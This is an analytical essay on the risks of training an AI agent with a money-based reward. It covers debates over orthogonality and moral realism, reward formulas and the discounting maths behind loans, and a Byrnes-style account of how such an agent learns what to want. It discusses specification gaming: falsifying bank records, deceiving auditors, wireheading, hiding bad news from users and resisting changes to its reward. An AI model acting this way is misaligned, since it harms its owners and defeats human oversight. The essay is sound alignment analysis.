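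Bostrom has a reply that works even if the realist is right that moral facts motivate everyone who fully comprehends them. An agent might still be a flawless planner and lack the faculty that full comprehension requires. This protects the orthogonality thesis, but on that assumption a machine with the extra faculty would behave well. The reply also leaves open whether a machine could become broadly intelligent without acquiring that faculty. It seems plausible for the money drive. To make money, an agent needs to predict what customers and juries will think is wrong. Predicting their opinions would be just as profitable whether or not those opinions moved the agent, so the reward would not obviously push it towards the fuller kind of understanding.

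Philosophers dispute all three parts of Häggström's Tall Order. If each part had an even chance of being true, and the parts were independent, the chance that all three are true would be only one in eight. These numbers are illustrative, and if one part is true, the others may well be more likely to be true. Häggström is sceptical that all three are true but thinks the probability is above zero, so moral realism lowers the risk from AI without removing it.

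True morality might also be bad for humans. If only the total amount of pleasure matters, a superintelligence acting on this might convert human bodies, along with everything else, into whatever arrangement of matter feels the most pleasure. Bostrom has considered a compromise in which humans would keep the Milky Way and the rest of the accessible universe would be used to maximise pleasure. Müller and Cannon see some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, though they don't endorse this view. Anyone who counts on moral truth to correct the money drive must therefore assume that it favours human survival.

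### Müller and Cannon's two kinds of intelligence

Müller and Cannon mainly criticize the standard argument that AI might wipe out humanity. As they reconstruct it, the first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is the orthogonality thesis. They accept both premises, but they think the argument is invalid because "intelligence" means something different in each. The first premise concerns general intelligence, which is human intelligence to a greater degree and so includes the ability to think about ethics. The second concerns instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways of reaching a given goal.

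Müller and Cannon then try using a single meaning of "intelligence" throughout. If both premises concern general intelligence, the orthogonality thesis becomes doubtful, because a general intelligence could reflect on its goals and revise them. If both concern instrumental intelligence, it becomes doubtful that humans would lose control. AlphaGo, a program that plays Go at a superhuman level, is harmless because it considers nothing outside the board. To become dangerous, a successor would have to think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, or realise that it can't win if someone switches it off. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that could think about things so far outside the game wouldn't also ask whether winning mattered.

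They compare instrumental intelligence to a foot soldier who looks for ways to carry out an order. General intelligence is more like an army commander, who keeps redefining the problem as the battle changes and may give up the battle to win the war. In another of their examples, an adult lets a child win at chess because the point of the game is for both of them to enjoy it. The commander and the adult each drop one aim for another that they already care about more. Neither reasons their way to a new final goal. An agent with the money drive could think just as flexibly, for instance by closing a failing business to protect the balance.

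Häggström rejects the distinction. He can hardly think of any aspect of intelligence that wouldn't serve some goal, so he treats all intelligence as instrumental, which gives the word the same meaning in both premises. Müller and Cannon list thoughts that the standard argument seems to rule out for the machine, such as the thought that keeping a promise is better than not keeping it, other things being equal. Häggström replies that a superintelligence could consider any thought that humans can, but might not conclude that it is true. A more intelligent agent is less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese. Likewise, if "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", the claim about promises is false, and a more intelligent machine is more likely to reject it.

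Müller and Cannon can answer that "better" doesn't mean that. The dispute then depends on whether "better" has a meaning that should motivate every agent, which leads back to moral realism and the claim that moral knowledge motivates. Müller and Cannon tried to make their case without assuming realism, but Häggström thinks they assume it throughout. He seems to be right that they need something like it, because the ability to reflect on goals doesn't determine what an agent will conclude.

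Byrnes largely avoids the charge of using "intelligence" in two senses, because he applies his argument to agents with general intelligence, including the ability to answer ethical questions. He therefore has to show that general intelligence doesn't bring moral motivation with it, but the sociopaths he relies on still have some social drives.

Müller and Cannon expect that highly capable instrumental AI could do significant damage if people design or use it badly, and add that they may be wrong about the standard argument. On their view, a trading system with the money drive could do serious harm long before it was general enough to question the value of money.

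### Hawkins and the cortex without drives

Hawkins, in *A Thousand Brains*, agrees that goals are separate from intelligence, but he finds this reassuring. He compares the cortex to a map, which people can use for good or ill but which has no goals of its own. In his example, the older parts of an animal's brain produce hunger. The cortex, without emotion, identifies two routes to food, one along a river and the other across a field where tigers live. The older parts associate tigers with danger and reject the second route. Hawkins concludes that a machine with only a cortex would have dangerous goals only if its designers made a deliberate effort to add them.

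Byrnes accepts the division of labour but points out that the example needs both parts. If nothing judges the routes, the animal has no reason to take either. Hawkins says that nobody would want to send construction robots to Mars and find them lying in the sun, so the designers of his machines would also have to write some reward function. Byrnes imagines an AI chief executive whose judging part rewards only a higher share price, which is close to a drive to increase a bank balance.

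He also finds a contradiction in Hawkins's book. Hawkins hopes that people, whom he identifies with the cortex, will learn to thwart the older parts of their brains. But if the cortex has no goals, it can't want to thwart anything.

Hawkins could respond by proposing to build the cortex alone and use it as a tool. One of Byrnes's readers suggested a similar design, with written prompts in place of drives. Such a machine would have no reward function in which to put the money drive. Byrnes was once enthusiastic about the idea, but he came to think that it offered less safety than he had hoped and that people would want machines that act for them anyway. He also doubts that such a machine would be very capable. To solve hard problems, a thinker has to learn when to break a problem into parts, when to brainstorm and when to abandon a dead end, and he thinks this learning depends on reward. He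 isn't certain of this, but he no longer expects a machine without rewards to be useful enough that people would agree never to build anything more capable.

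## Writing a drive for money as a reward function

A programmer who wants a machine to make money could write that drive in about one line of code. The code reads the account balance, subtracts the previous reading and passes the difference to the learning algorithm as the reward. Accounting software already reads bank balances automatically, so the programmer wouldn't need to invent anything.

Nobody knows how to write code that detects kindness. A program can count gifts or polite words, but swindlers also give gifts and speak politely. An act's kindness depends on its motive and its effect on the other person, and a program can't measure either directly. A developer could have a language model rate the agent's kindness from a log of its behaviour, but the agent could learn to act in ways that the model rates highly even when they aren't kind.

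Byrnes makes a similar point about honesty in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025). A penalty for lying sounds like a good idea, but in code it is the same as a penalty for getting caught lying, which sounds like a bad idea. This is because the program can apply the penalty only when it detects the lie.

### Would developers choose this reward?

Byrnes expects that a researcher told to build a money-making AI would use the bank balance as the reward, partly because it is convenient and partly because he thinks it would work for a while. An AI that isn't clever enough to find unintended methods can raise the balance only by doing roughly the work its developers intended. They would get good results and profits, so they would have little reason to look for a different reward until the AI became capable enough for this one to fail.

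Byrnes also expects enormous demand, because a company that could hire unlimited copies of Jeff Bezos for a dollar an hour could tell each one to found and run a new business. He calls this a quadrillion-dollar proposition. Yet researchers, he says, give little thought to what to reward. A 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning will probably have a few paragraphs on that question, and the rest will be about how to maximise whatever reward the programmer has chosen.

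Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, come close to recommending rewards of this kind. They argue that an AI trained to satisfy human judges can't discover strategies that the judges fail to appreciate. They therefore propose that future agents learn from "grounded" rewards, which measure what their actions do in the world. Their list of possible signals includes profit, sales and income, along with exam results, energy consumption and likes.

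They accept that a single signal, such as profit, seems a poor basis for a general-purpose AI that people can direct towards whatever they want, so they sketch a reward function that is itself a neural network. It selects and combines signals to suit the user's goal. For a user who wants to get fitter, it might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. For a shopkeeper, it would presumably use sales and costs. If the user is dissatisfied, their feedback changes the combination. The money drive would then be one of many possible settings, and the user could change it.

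Byrnes objects that a flexible choice of rewards doesn't help if every available reward would lead a capable agent to behave dangerously. This seems right if the only choices are simple measurements such as profit and heart rate. Silver and Sutton could answer that the reward also depends on the user's feedback, but then the agent has a reason to influence that feedback, for instance by hiding bad news from the shopkeeper.

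The paper therefore supports the prediction that developers will treat money as a natural part of the reward, which is weaker than Byrnes's prediction. There are also reasons to doubt that developers would use the bank balance alone.

Many developers have already moved away from handwritten rewards. In the lecture notes *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) considers it too difficult to write a safe reward function by hand for a complex domain. Developers can instead train a reward function on people's choices between examples of behaviour, or have an AI judge behaviour against written principles. One of Byrnes's readers pointed out that companies already train language models using AI judges. They might also have an AI judge whether a business agent ran the business well. That would avoid the money drive but might not avoid its problems, since Van Roy warns that agents can still exploit errors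 in learned rewards.

An AI would also learn slowly from a bank balance, because a company's balance in December depends on thousands of decisions made over the year, and on luck. Knox, in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, says that such long-delayed rewards are harder to use than demonstrations or human preferences, although they can take an agent well beyond what people could demonstrate. Developers would probably add rewards for things that happen sooner, such as answering a customer. This is called reward shaping, and it seems to be a strong habit. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly doctoral students, to train an agent to find food and water in a small grid. The available algorithms could learn the task from a simple reward for not being hungry, but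 97% of the participants added other rewards.

Developers would also correct the faults they noticed. In a separate survey of 24 experts, 92% had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. If an agent took out pointless loans during testing, its developers would presumably change the reward. But testing only helps developers fix faults that show up in the tests. In the grid experiment, most participants wrote rewards that worked when the food and water were close together, and 53% wrote rewards that failed when the two were far apart. Knox also describes a review of published reward functions for self-driving cars. Of the nine the reviewers could check, seven gave a higher total reward to a car that crashed halfway to its destination than to one that stayed parked.

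Byrnes's prediction is therefore most plausible in a weaker form: if businesses train capable agents by reinforcement, some measure of money will probably make up a large part of the reward, with various additions and patches. The pure money drive is a useful simplification of such a reward because we can work out its consequences exactly.

### Level, change or final balance

A programmer who decides to reward the balance still has to choose a formula. Let B(t) be the balance at the end of month t, and B(0) the balance at the start. There are three obvious versions:

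- **Level:** each month's reward is the balance, B(t).
- **Change:** each month's reward is the rise or fall since the month before, B(t) − B(t−1).
- **Final balance:** the agent gets nothing until the last month, T, and then gets B(T).

If an account holds 100,000 and nothing happens to it, the level version pays 100,000 every month and the change version pays nothing.

The agent tries to maximise its total reward. When a task never ends, that total can be infinite, so programmers usually multiply each reward by a discount factor g, slightly below 1, for each month the agent must wait. If g is 0.99, a reward a year away counts for about 89% of its full value. Knox reports that the learning algorithms in research papers usually use 0.99 or less, and that he has never seen a value above 0.999.

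With endless time and a constant discount factor, the level and change versions turn out to rank plans in the same order. Consider one dollar that arrives in month k and stays in the account forever. The change version pays for it once, with a weight of g<sup>k−1</sup>. The level version pays for it in month k and every month after that, which comes to

g<sup>k−1</sup> × (1 + g + g<sup>2</sup> + …) = g<sup>k−1</sup> / (1 − g).

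The level version therefore gives 1/(1 − g) times as much reward for a deposit, or 100 times as much if g is 0.99. The penalty for a withdrawal is larger by the same ratio. Any plan amounts to a series of deposits and withdrawals, so the ratio holds for the whole plan. The only exception is the money there at the start, which adds to the level reward every month but never counts as a change.

To put this in a formula, let L be the discounted sum of the levels and C the discounted sum of the changes:

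L = B(1) + gB(2) + g<sup>2</sup>B(3) + …

C = [B(1) − B(0)] + g[B(2) − B(1)] + g<sup>2</sup>[B(3) − B(2)] + …

The positive terms in C add up to L. The negative terms are B(0) + gB(1) + g<sup>2</sup>B(2) + …, which equals B(0) + gL. Subtracting one from the other gives

C = (1 − g)L − B(0).

The starting balance is the same for every plan, and 1 − g is positive, so the plan with the highest L also has the highest C. This assumes that both sums are finite. If g were 0.99, both would be infinite if the balance grew by more than about 1% a month forever.

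Two reward functions with the same best plan may still train different agents. Booth and colleagues tested 5,196 reward functions for the grid task and ranked them by how well agents trained on them performed. When they changed the discount factor or the learning rate, the new ranking was almost unrelated to the old one. The level version could be hard to learn from in practice, because a large balance produces a large reward each month whatever the agent does, and one extra sale barely changes that reward.

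Programmers often divide training into episodes that end after a set time, and then the two versions no longer rank plans the same way. Suppose an episode lasts T months and the programmer doesn't discount. The monthly changes add up to B(T) − B(0), because each month's closing balance is the next month's opening balance, so the change version ranks plans by the final balance. The level version adds up every month's balance, so a plan can score well by bringing in money early, even if the money is gone by the end.

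Suppose an account starts empty and the episode lasts 12 months. One plan earns 5,000 in the first month and loses it all in the last. Another makes no money until the last month, when it earns 20,000. The level version gives the first plan 55,000 and the second 20,000, so the plan that ends with nothing scores higher. The other two versions give the plans 0 and 20,000, respectively.

If rewards are discounted within an episode, the formula for C has an extra term, g<sup>T</sup>B(T), so the change version gives the closing balance more weight than the level version does. The change version also no longer matches the final-balance version exactly, because earlier gains count for more.

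The agent may also be able to affect when the episode ends. Knox points out that adding a constant to every reward can change the best plan unless all episodes have the same length. Suppose a developer wants the balance to stay above 50,000, and so gives the agent a reward of B(t) − 50,000 each month until the business goes bankrupt. An agent with only 10,000 in the account receives a reward of −40,000 every month. If the balance is unlikely to recover, the agent's best plan is to go bankrupt quickly.

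The change version seems the safest of the three, and it follows Knox's advice to choose per-step rewards that add up to the outcome the designer cares about. But developers might well write the level version. In the grid experiment, 83% of the participants set rewards by asking how good each situation was, without working out how the rewards would accumulate. One of them gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, and 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty. The best strategy under that reward was to keep drinking forever and never look for food.

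### A loan

A loan shows how much these details matter. Suppose the agent can borrow 10,000 in month 1, leave it in the account, and repay 11,000 twelve months later. The owner ends up 1,000 poorer.

Under the change version with endless time, the loan adds 10,000 − 11,000g<sup>12</sup> to the agent's total reward. This is about +250 when g is 0.99, so the agent should borrow, and about −869 when g is 0.999, so it should refuse. The loan breaks even when g<sup>12</sup> equals 10/11, or when g is about 0.992.

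This happens because the discount factor g works like an interest rate. An agent with a monthly g of 0.99 values 100 today as much as about 113 in a year, so a loan at 10% looks cheap. With a g of 0.999, it values 100 today as much as about 101 in a year, and the same loan looks expensive. Programmers don't usually choose g with loans in mind, and Knox says a lower value mainly helps keep training stable.

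The following table gives the loan's effect on total reward, compared with not borrowing.

| Version | Endless, g = 0.99 | Endless, g = 0.999 | 24 months, no discounting | 12 months, no discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | about +25,000 | about −869,000 | +108,000 | +120,000 |
| Change | about +250 | about −869 | −1,000 | +10,000 |
| Final balance | not defined | not defined | −1,000 | +10,000 |

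The level and change versions agree on whether to borrow in the first two columns, as the formula requires, but not in the 24-month episode. Under the level version, the loan adds 10,000 to the reward in each of the first 12 months and subtracts only 1,000 in each of the last 12. Without discounting, borrowing would give the higher total reward until the episode ran for at least ten years after the repayment.

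In the 12-month episode, repayment comes after the end, so borrowing increases the agent's total reward under every version. The interest rate makes no difference, because the repayment never reduces that reward. The agent should therefore borrow as much as anyone will lend.

The length of a step also matters. Suppose the programmer pays the reward daily and keeps the usual g of 0.99. The repayment is now 365 steps away and is discounted to less than 3% of its value, so under the change version the loan is worth about +9,700. With a daily g of 0.999, the loan is still worth about +2,400. The agent would refuse the loan only if g were above roughly 0.9997, which is higher than any value Knox has seen in a learning algorithm.

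He recommends not discounting when a task has an end. That would remove the impatience, but the programmer would still have to make sure every debt came due before the episode ended.

### What the balance leaves out

The obvious fix is to subtract debts from the balance. Borrowing 10,000 would then earn no reward, since the debt would cancel the deposit, and the agent would lose 1,000 when it paid the interest. This works for a bank loan that appears in the accounts. It works less well for unpaid suppliers, promised refunds or a lawsuit that nobody has filed yet, because the program would have to find these obligations and estimate their size instead of simply reading a number.

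The balance leaves out other things the owner cares about:

- **Purchasing power.** If the balance rises by 5% while prices rise by 10%, the owner can buy less than before, but the agent still earns a positive reward.
- **The owner's consent.** An agent with the authority to sell the owner's house could do so and deposit the proceeds. The balance would rise even if the owner wanted to keep the house.
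- **The source of the funds.** A payment from a satisfied customer and the savings of a swindled widow raise the balance in the same way.

The balance also doesn't show what the money is for, so rewarding it treats a means as an end. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) use a small mathematical example to show how badly this confusion can turn out. Their agent starts in a state where nothing happens and that it can only rarely leave. It then passes through a means state, where it loses 1 point per step, to an end state, where it gains many points, before returning to the start.

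Suppose the end is worth 100 points and the agent typically waits a thousand steps for a chance to leave the starting state. If it always moves on towards the end, it averages about 0.1 points per step. Suppose the designer also mistakenly gives it 5 points, only a twentieth of the value of the end, for each step spent at the means. The agent then does best by stopping there and collecting 5 points per step forever. By the designer's real standard, it loses 1 point per step, the worst possible average.

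Their theorem covers only this three-state example, but they expect the same problem in more complicated settings where the end is hard to reach often and the means is easy to hold on to. Money often fits this description. For example, a charity that saves for years to pay for a vaccine trial can run a trial only occasionally, but it can keep money in the bank indefinitely. An agent with the money drive would have no reason to pay for the trial unless the trial would bring in more money later. The money drive is also a much larger error than the one in the three-state example, because it rewards the means and gives the end no value.

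A learned reward can go wrong in the same way. Van Roy describes an experiment with the video game Montezuma's Revenge in which researchers trained a reward function on people's choices between short stretches of play. People preferred stretches in which the agent climbed the ladder toward the key, so the agent climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there.

### Specification gaming

Byrnes expects the money drive to fail once the AI is competent enough to find strategies its designers didn't have in mind, such as borrowing money or hacking into the bank's website. Both are examples of specification gaming, which many researchers call reward hacking. An agent does this when it scores well on the reward as written in a way its designer did not intend. Van Roy illustrates it with King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then turned his food and his daughter to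 gold.

The two examples involve different weaknesses. After the loan, the bank's record correctly shows another 10,000 in the account, and the reward function works as the programmer wrote it. The mistake is that the programmer wanted profit but rewarded the balance. Subtracting debts from the balance largely corrects this.

If the agent alters the bank's records, the recorded balance goes up but no money arrives. The reward function measures money only indirectly. A customer pays, the bank updates its database, a program reads the database, and the reward function uses the result. Interference at any step before the reward function will produce the same reward as a real payment. Changing the formula won't help, because rewards based on the level of the balance, its change or its final value all depend on the same record, as would capped or logarithmic versions.

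The programmer could add a large penalty for tampering, but the code can penalise only the tampering it detects, which is the same problem Byrnes describes with lying. An independent audit of the account would make detection more likely, and a developer should use one. However, the audit would also give an agent that was capable enough a reason to try to deceive the auditor.

Silver and Sutton suggest that people can correct a bad reward as they go along. In their example, an agent maximises paperclip production, and signs of human concern lead the system to change the reward before the agent uses up the Earth's resources. They compare this to how people adjust the targets they set for each other when someone games those targets, and they admit that it doesn't guarantee perfect alignment.

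This could work well for the loan. An owner who sees an interest charge on the statement can complain, and the system can start counting debts. It is much less reliable for tampering, because the statement would show a high balance and the owner might be pleased with it. Correction also requires the agent to let people change its reward, even when the change would mean less money.

An agent with the money drive would not necessarily attack a bank. The reward function determines how much reward the agent would get from tampering, but an agent that has only earned money through sales has never received that reward. Whether it would want to tamper depends on what it has learned to value.

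## How the agent comes to want money and judges its plans

An agent with the money drive has to learn to want money, as people do. Before training, it has no concept of a bank balance, so it can't want a higher one.

### How people come to want money

In *Money as tool, money as drug*, Lea and Webley (2006) argue that people can't have a money instinct. Money is only about 3,000 years old, too recent for significant genetic adaptation. People from cultures without money also take it up quickly when they move to a culture that uses it. Lea and Webley therefore compare two other explanations of why money motivates people so strongly.

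Under Tool Theory, people want money only because it gets them other things they want. Under Drug Theory, money also triggers motives that evolved for something else, without serving their original purpose. Saccharin does this to the taste for sugar, and a cardboard disc does it to the courtship instinct of male grayling butterflies. Lea and Webley suggest that money triggers human instincts for trading and for playing with objects.

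They think Tool Theory explains a good deal but not everything. People judge sums of money partly by face value, even when inflation has changed what the money will buy. Young British adults thought cash was an unsuitable present for their mothers, even though their mothers could spend it on anything. In one brain-imaging experiment, immediate payments activated regions associated with immediate reward, even though the payments were vouchers for an online bookshop and participants had to wait days for any books.

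This evidence is mixed. Difficulty with the arithmetic of inflation could explain the first finding, and rules about presents may reflect what a gift expresses more than how much people want money. The brain scans suggest that money has a value of its own in the brain, but that value could come from ordinary learning as easily as from an instinct for trading. Lea and Webley themselves say that the failure of Tool Theory wouldn't make Drug Theory satisfactory. In *Money*, their reply to critics, they still hold that money is both a tool and a drug.

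Experiments with chimpanzees show how ordinary learning can give value to a useless object. In the 1930s, John Wolfe trained six young chimpanzees at Yale to use a slot machine that delivered one grape for each poker chip, according to Natural History's *Pick from the Past*. From this and later work, Brosnan and de Waal (2005) conclude that chimpanzees can connect a token's value with food and respond to both in similar ways.

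Some writers took Wolfe's results as a sign of higher mental processes in which the chip served as a symbol. The behaviourist B. F. Skinner thought conditioning was enough to explain the results, and he trained a rat to behave in a similar way to show this, as he recalls in *Cumulative Record*. The rat's behaviour suggests that an animal can work for tokens without much understanding, though it doesn't prove that the chimpanzees lacked it.

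Skinner explained money along the same lines. An object that repeatedly accompanies food becomes rewarding to a hungry animal, and if it accompanies many different rewards, it stays rewarding whichever of them the animal currently lacks. Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *A goal-centric outlook on learning*, describe a similar process in reinforcement learning terms. An agent that often reaches its rewards through the same intermediate state can store a value for that state and may then prefer it without working out each time where it leads. They also point out that people can immediately value something new if it fits a goal they already have, so repeated pairing can't be the whole explanation in humans.

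John Stuart Mill described the result in chapter 4 of *Utilitarianism* (1863). He wrote that money is originally no more desirable than a heap of shiny pebbles and is valuable only for what it will buy. Yet many people come to want it for itself. Their desire to own it can exceed their desire to spend it, and can keep growing while their desires for other things fade. Mill concluded that for such people money has changed from a means to happiness into a part of it. He used the example to argue that people could come to value virtue for itself in the same way.

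A person's desire for money begins with rewards for other things, such as food, comfort and esteem. An agent rewarded directly for a rising bank balance skips that stage, but it still has to learn which of its concepts to associate with the reward, so it could learn something its programmers did not expect.

### From a payment to a desire

Byrnes explains this kind of learning with the example of prinsesstårta, a Swedish cake that he ate once and has wanted again since. His account can be adapted to an agent that runs an online lamp shop.

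The agent first needs a model of its world, which it builds mostly by predicting what it will observe next and correcting its mistakes. From this it learns that customers ask questions, that discounts bring in orders, and that a number on the bank's website goes up after someone pays. It can learn all this without a reward, and knowing it doesn't make the agent want anything.

Then a customer buys a lamp, the balance rises and the agent receives a reward. The agent may have predicted the payment, but its value function started out random, and nothing had yet trained it to rate the event highly. Byrnes draws the same distinction about the cake. Before his first bite, he would have said it would taste good, but he had no gut feeling that it would.

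The learning algorithm now corrects the value function by raising the value of whichever concepts were active in the agent's thinking when the reward arrived, such as "customer", "sale" and "balance going up". Byrnes calls this step credit assignment. It changes what the agent wants, unlike learning a fact such as that Kampala is the capital of Uganda, which changes only what the agent knows.

The value then spreads to earlier thoughts. Byrnes compares the brain's method to temporal difference learning, a standard technique that corrects each estimate using the one that follows it:

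new value = old value + a × (reward + next value − old value)

Here a is the learning rate, which sets the size of each correction. Suppose a is 0.5, a payment brings a reward of 8, and three thoughts always come before the payment: the idle thought of selling a lamp, a workable plan to sell one, and sending an offer. All three start with a value of 0.

| | Idle thought | Workable plan | Sending the offer |
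|---|---|---|---|
| After the first sale | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| After the second sale | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| After the third sale | 1 | 4 | 7 |

If every idle thought led to a sale, all three values would eventually approach 8. In practice, many lead nowhere. If only half of them turned into workable plans, the value of an idle thought would settle at around 4, while a workable plan would still be worth about 8. A thought about making money therefore tends to be worth more the closer it is to a payment.

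Byrnes thinks a brain learns this general pattern very early in life. Once a new thing becomes desirable, idle thoughts about it immediately seem a little attractive, plans to get it seem more attractive, and deciding to carry out a plan seems even more attractive. If the lamp agent works the same way, it won't need three sales of every new product before it starts planning to sell more. But Byrnes admits that he has no rigorous model of this step and relies partly on intuition.

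### How the agent compares plans

In Byrnes's model, two parts of the Learning Subsystem work with the Steering Subsystem to turn the agent's desire into action. The Thought Generator, which he identifies roughly with the cortex, contains the world-model and produces the agent's thoughts. He uses "thought" broadly to include plans, memories, perceptions and ideas. The Thought Assessors, the learned predictors that connect concepts to the Steering Subsystem, then score each thought.

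One of these assessors is the value function, and others make narrower predictions, such as whether a thought will lead to eating. The Steering Subsystem combines their scores with its own information to produce a final score, called the thought's valence. It can accept the value function's estimate or override it when it has better information. In the lamp shop, the code would normally accept the estimate while the agent was only thinking, and use the real reward when a payment came in.

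If the verdict is good, the thought grows stronger, stays active and can begin to control behaviour. If the verdict is bad, the Thought Generator drops the thought and produces another. The lamp agent might think of emailing last year's customers, then of offering them a free bulb with each lamp. If the second plan scores higher, it replaces the first. If it scores lower, the agent returns to the first plan or tries another variation.

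Byrnes believes that brains have to compare complicated plans one after another, because the same neurons help represent each one. Recordings from rats at a fork in a maze fit this idea: activity in the hippocampus suggests that the rats imagine first one route and then the other. A computer could assess many plans at once, so a money-making agent might not share this limitation.

One of Byrnes's readers objected to the idea that the agent prefers thoughts in which a valued concept is active. Vividly imagining a cake seems to activate the concept of eating cake more strongly than looking up the way to a cash machine does, but looking up the way is more likely to lead to cake. Similarly, an agent might prefer imagining a huge bank balance to filling in the shop's tax return. Byrnes replied that something in the brain must distinguish fantasies from workable plans, since people can tell them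 apart, and that the value function would soon learn that workable plans are better at bringing rewards. He later rewrote his explanation so it no longer depended on how strongly a concept is active.

He also thinks people keep fantasising partly because imagining something pleasant can itself produce reward. The money drive wouldn't reward an agent for imagining a larger bank balance, because doing so doesn't change the actual balance. The agent might therefore waste less time daydreaming than a person with a similar ambition.

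The agent scores plans using past learning, so a plan's score can differ from the reward the agent expects from it. Byrnes, for example, has never taken cocaine and believes it would produce very intense feelings, but the idea of taking it leaves him mostly unmoved. People become addicted by using cocaine, not by reading about it. Similarly, an agent could understand that a certain attack on the bank would bring an enormous reward and still have no desire to carry it out. But if it once tampered with the balance by accident and received the reward, it could learn to want to do so again.

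This protection depends on the design. MuZero, for example, learns to predict rewards as well as values, and it adds the two when it compares moves. An agent that planned this way could be drawn to any action it predicted would be rewarding. Its predictions would still come from experience, but they might generalise from small payments to a large theft. Even in Byrnes's design, the agent may find an unfamiliar plan attractive if the plan involves something it has already learned to value.

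### Four things the agent might want

In ordinary business, four things happen together: the shop makes a sale, its owner has more money to spend, the number in the bank's ledger rises, and the agent receives a reward. Credit assignment could make the agent want any one of them, or some mixture.

The difference would show only in situations where the agent could get some of the four without the others. The table below lists some of these situations and shows whether an agent that wanted only one of the four would see any gain in them.

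| Situation | Wants sales | Wants spendable money | Wants a higher ledger number | Wants the reward signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A relative leaves the owner money, paid into the account | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A customer buys a lamp, and the payment goes to a charity | Yes | No | No | No |
| The owner receives cash and puts it in a safe | No | Yes | No | No |
| Someone falsifies the ledger so that it shows a higher balance | No | No | Yes | Yes |
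| Someone alters the reward code so that it always returns a high number | No | No | No | Yes |

The programmer could write exactly the same reward code in all four cases, since the code alone doesn't determine which concepts the agent comes to value. For example, suppose that the value function adds a number for "sale" to a number for "ledger going up", and that each payment again brings a reward of 8. If both concepts are active at every payment and the agent learns about them equally fast, each ends up with a value of 4. But if the agent doesn't see the bank's website for the first few months, "sale" may already have a value of 8 when the ledger comes into view. The value function then already predicts the reward correctly, so there is no error to correct and "ledger going up" stays at 0.

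Both agents value an ordinary sale at 8, so no number of ordinary sales would reveal the difference between them. But the first would value a falsified ledger at 4, and the second would value it at 0. Byrnes calls this a "Finders Keepers" effect, because the first concept that predicts a reward well tends to keep the credit. He thinks it is related to blocking in animal conditioning, where an animal learns little about a new signal if an old one already predicts the same outcome.

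The agent may also credit the wrong thought if customers pay thirty days after they order, because it may be thinking about something else when the money arrives. Byrnes gives the example of someone who is thinking about a television show when a stranger punches him in the back. The brain seems to turn its attention to the attack before it assigns blame; otherwise the victim would come to dread the show.

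Brains can also connect events that are further apart in time. People and animals may develop a lasting dislike of a food they ate a few hours before falling ill, apparently because the neurons that represented the taste stay in a special state for hours. A programmer could build something similar into the lamp agent by keeping the concepts involved in each sale marked until the customer pays. This would make the agent more likely to develop a desire for sales.

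Programmers could also restrict the inputs to the value function. Rats easily learn to fear a sound that comes before an electric shock, and to feel sick at a taste that comes before nausea, but they don't easily learn to fear a taste or feel sick at a sound, possibly because the part of the brain that predicts nausea receives information about tastes but not sounds. Similarly, if the value function received information about customers but not bank records, it could hardly learn to value those records. But programmers would first have to find those concepts inside a trained network, and the restriction might make the agent less competent.

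To want the reward signal itself, and not just sales, the agent has to form a concept of its own reward and assign credit to that concept. Researchers call the pursuit of reward for its own sake wireheading, after experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains until they collapsed. Byrnes thinks nearly everyone has a weak version of this desire, since people want to feel good, but that most people want other things as well. He expects programmers would find it hard to prevent even a weak version in an AI. A reader suggested hiding the reward from the agent's world-model, but conceded that this would stop working if the agent learned to inspect its own software.

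### When a means becomes an end

Three of the four candidates are goals the programmer might have accepted or at least foreseen. The agent may also come to want things that merely help it make money. For example, it might build a mailing list because mailing lists bring in customers, and later want a longer list whether or not anyone on it buys lamps.

Byrnes illustrates the change with his first smartphone. Initially, he took it out of his pocket only to check Twitter. The thought "I'm going to pull out my phone and check Twitter" appealed to him because of its second half. After many repetitions, credit assignment also attached value to the first half, and he began taking out the phone without knowing why.

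He sees no sign that the brain keeps separate records for means and ends. If the mailing list has a value of 5, the value function uses that number whether the agent learned it because lists lead to sales or because the programmers directly rewarded long lists. The lack of separate records would explain why people often have to think before they can say whether they want something for its own sake. It also provides a mechanism for Mill's observation about money.

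The agent's world-model may contain the fact that a mailing list is useful only if the people on it buy something, and the agent can use that fact to plan. But in Byrnes's account, knowing this doesn't automatically lower the value the agent assigns to the list. That value falls if the agent keeps spending money on names that produce no sales, because the reward is then lower than predicted. Without such experiences, or if learning has stopped, the agent can keep wanting the list after it is no longer useful.

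This complicates Häggström's argument that an agent would judge any change of goals by the effect on its final goal. An agent of Byrnes's type has no separate list of final goals to consult. It can explicitly think "I only want money", and that thought may influence it, but it will still find mailing lists attractive. It may therefore behave less consistently than Häggström's paperclip maximiser.

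Programmers might be able to record where each concept got its value, which the brain doesn't seem to do. Byrnes imagines labelling each valued concept with the drive or other concept that gave it its value, though he doesn't know whether this would work. He also suggests training a separate value function for each drive, so that programmers could see which drive made a plan attractive. That could be useful in an agent with several drives, but if money were the only drive, every valued concept would trace back to it, and programmers couldn't tell from the scores whether the agent wanted sales or a higher number in the ledger.

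### Continuing to train desires, or stopping

Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when an agent learns to want something that accompanied reward in training but differs from what the reward measures. Suppose the lamp agent's developers set all the prices during training, so that every sale made a profit, and the agent learned to want sales. If they then let it set its own prices, it could sell lamps for less than they cost and be pleased with the orders while the balance fell.

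Continued training would probably correct this. Each unprofitable sale would lower the balance and bring a negative reward, so the agent would come to value sales at such prices less. The developers would have to accept the losses in the meantime. But the same training would move the agent closer to wanting exactly what the reward function measures, the number in the ledger. If the agent found a way to raise that number without earning money, the reward would reinforce that behavior.

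Byrnes describes this dilemma in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025). "Sculpting" is his term for how reward gradually shapes what an agent wants. Too little sculpting leaves the agent with desires that fit its reward badly, which can cause goal misgeneralisation. With too much, its desires fit the reward function so closely that they include the function's mistakes, which causes specification gaming. Some sculpting is unavoidable, because an agent with none would want nothing in particular.

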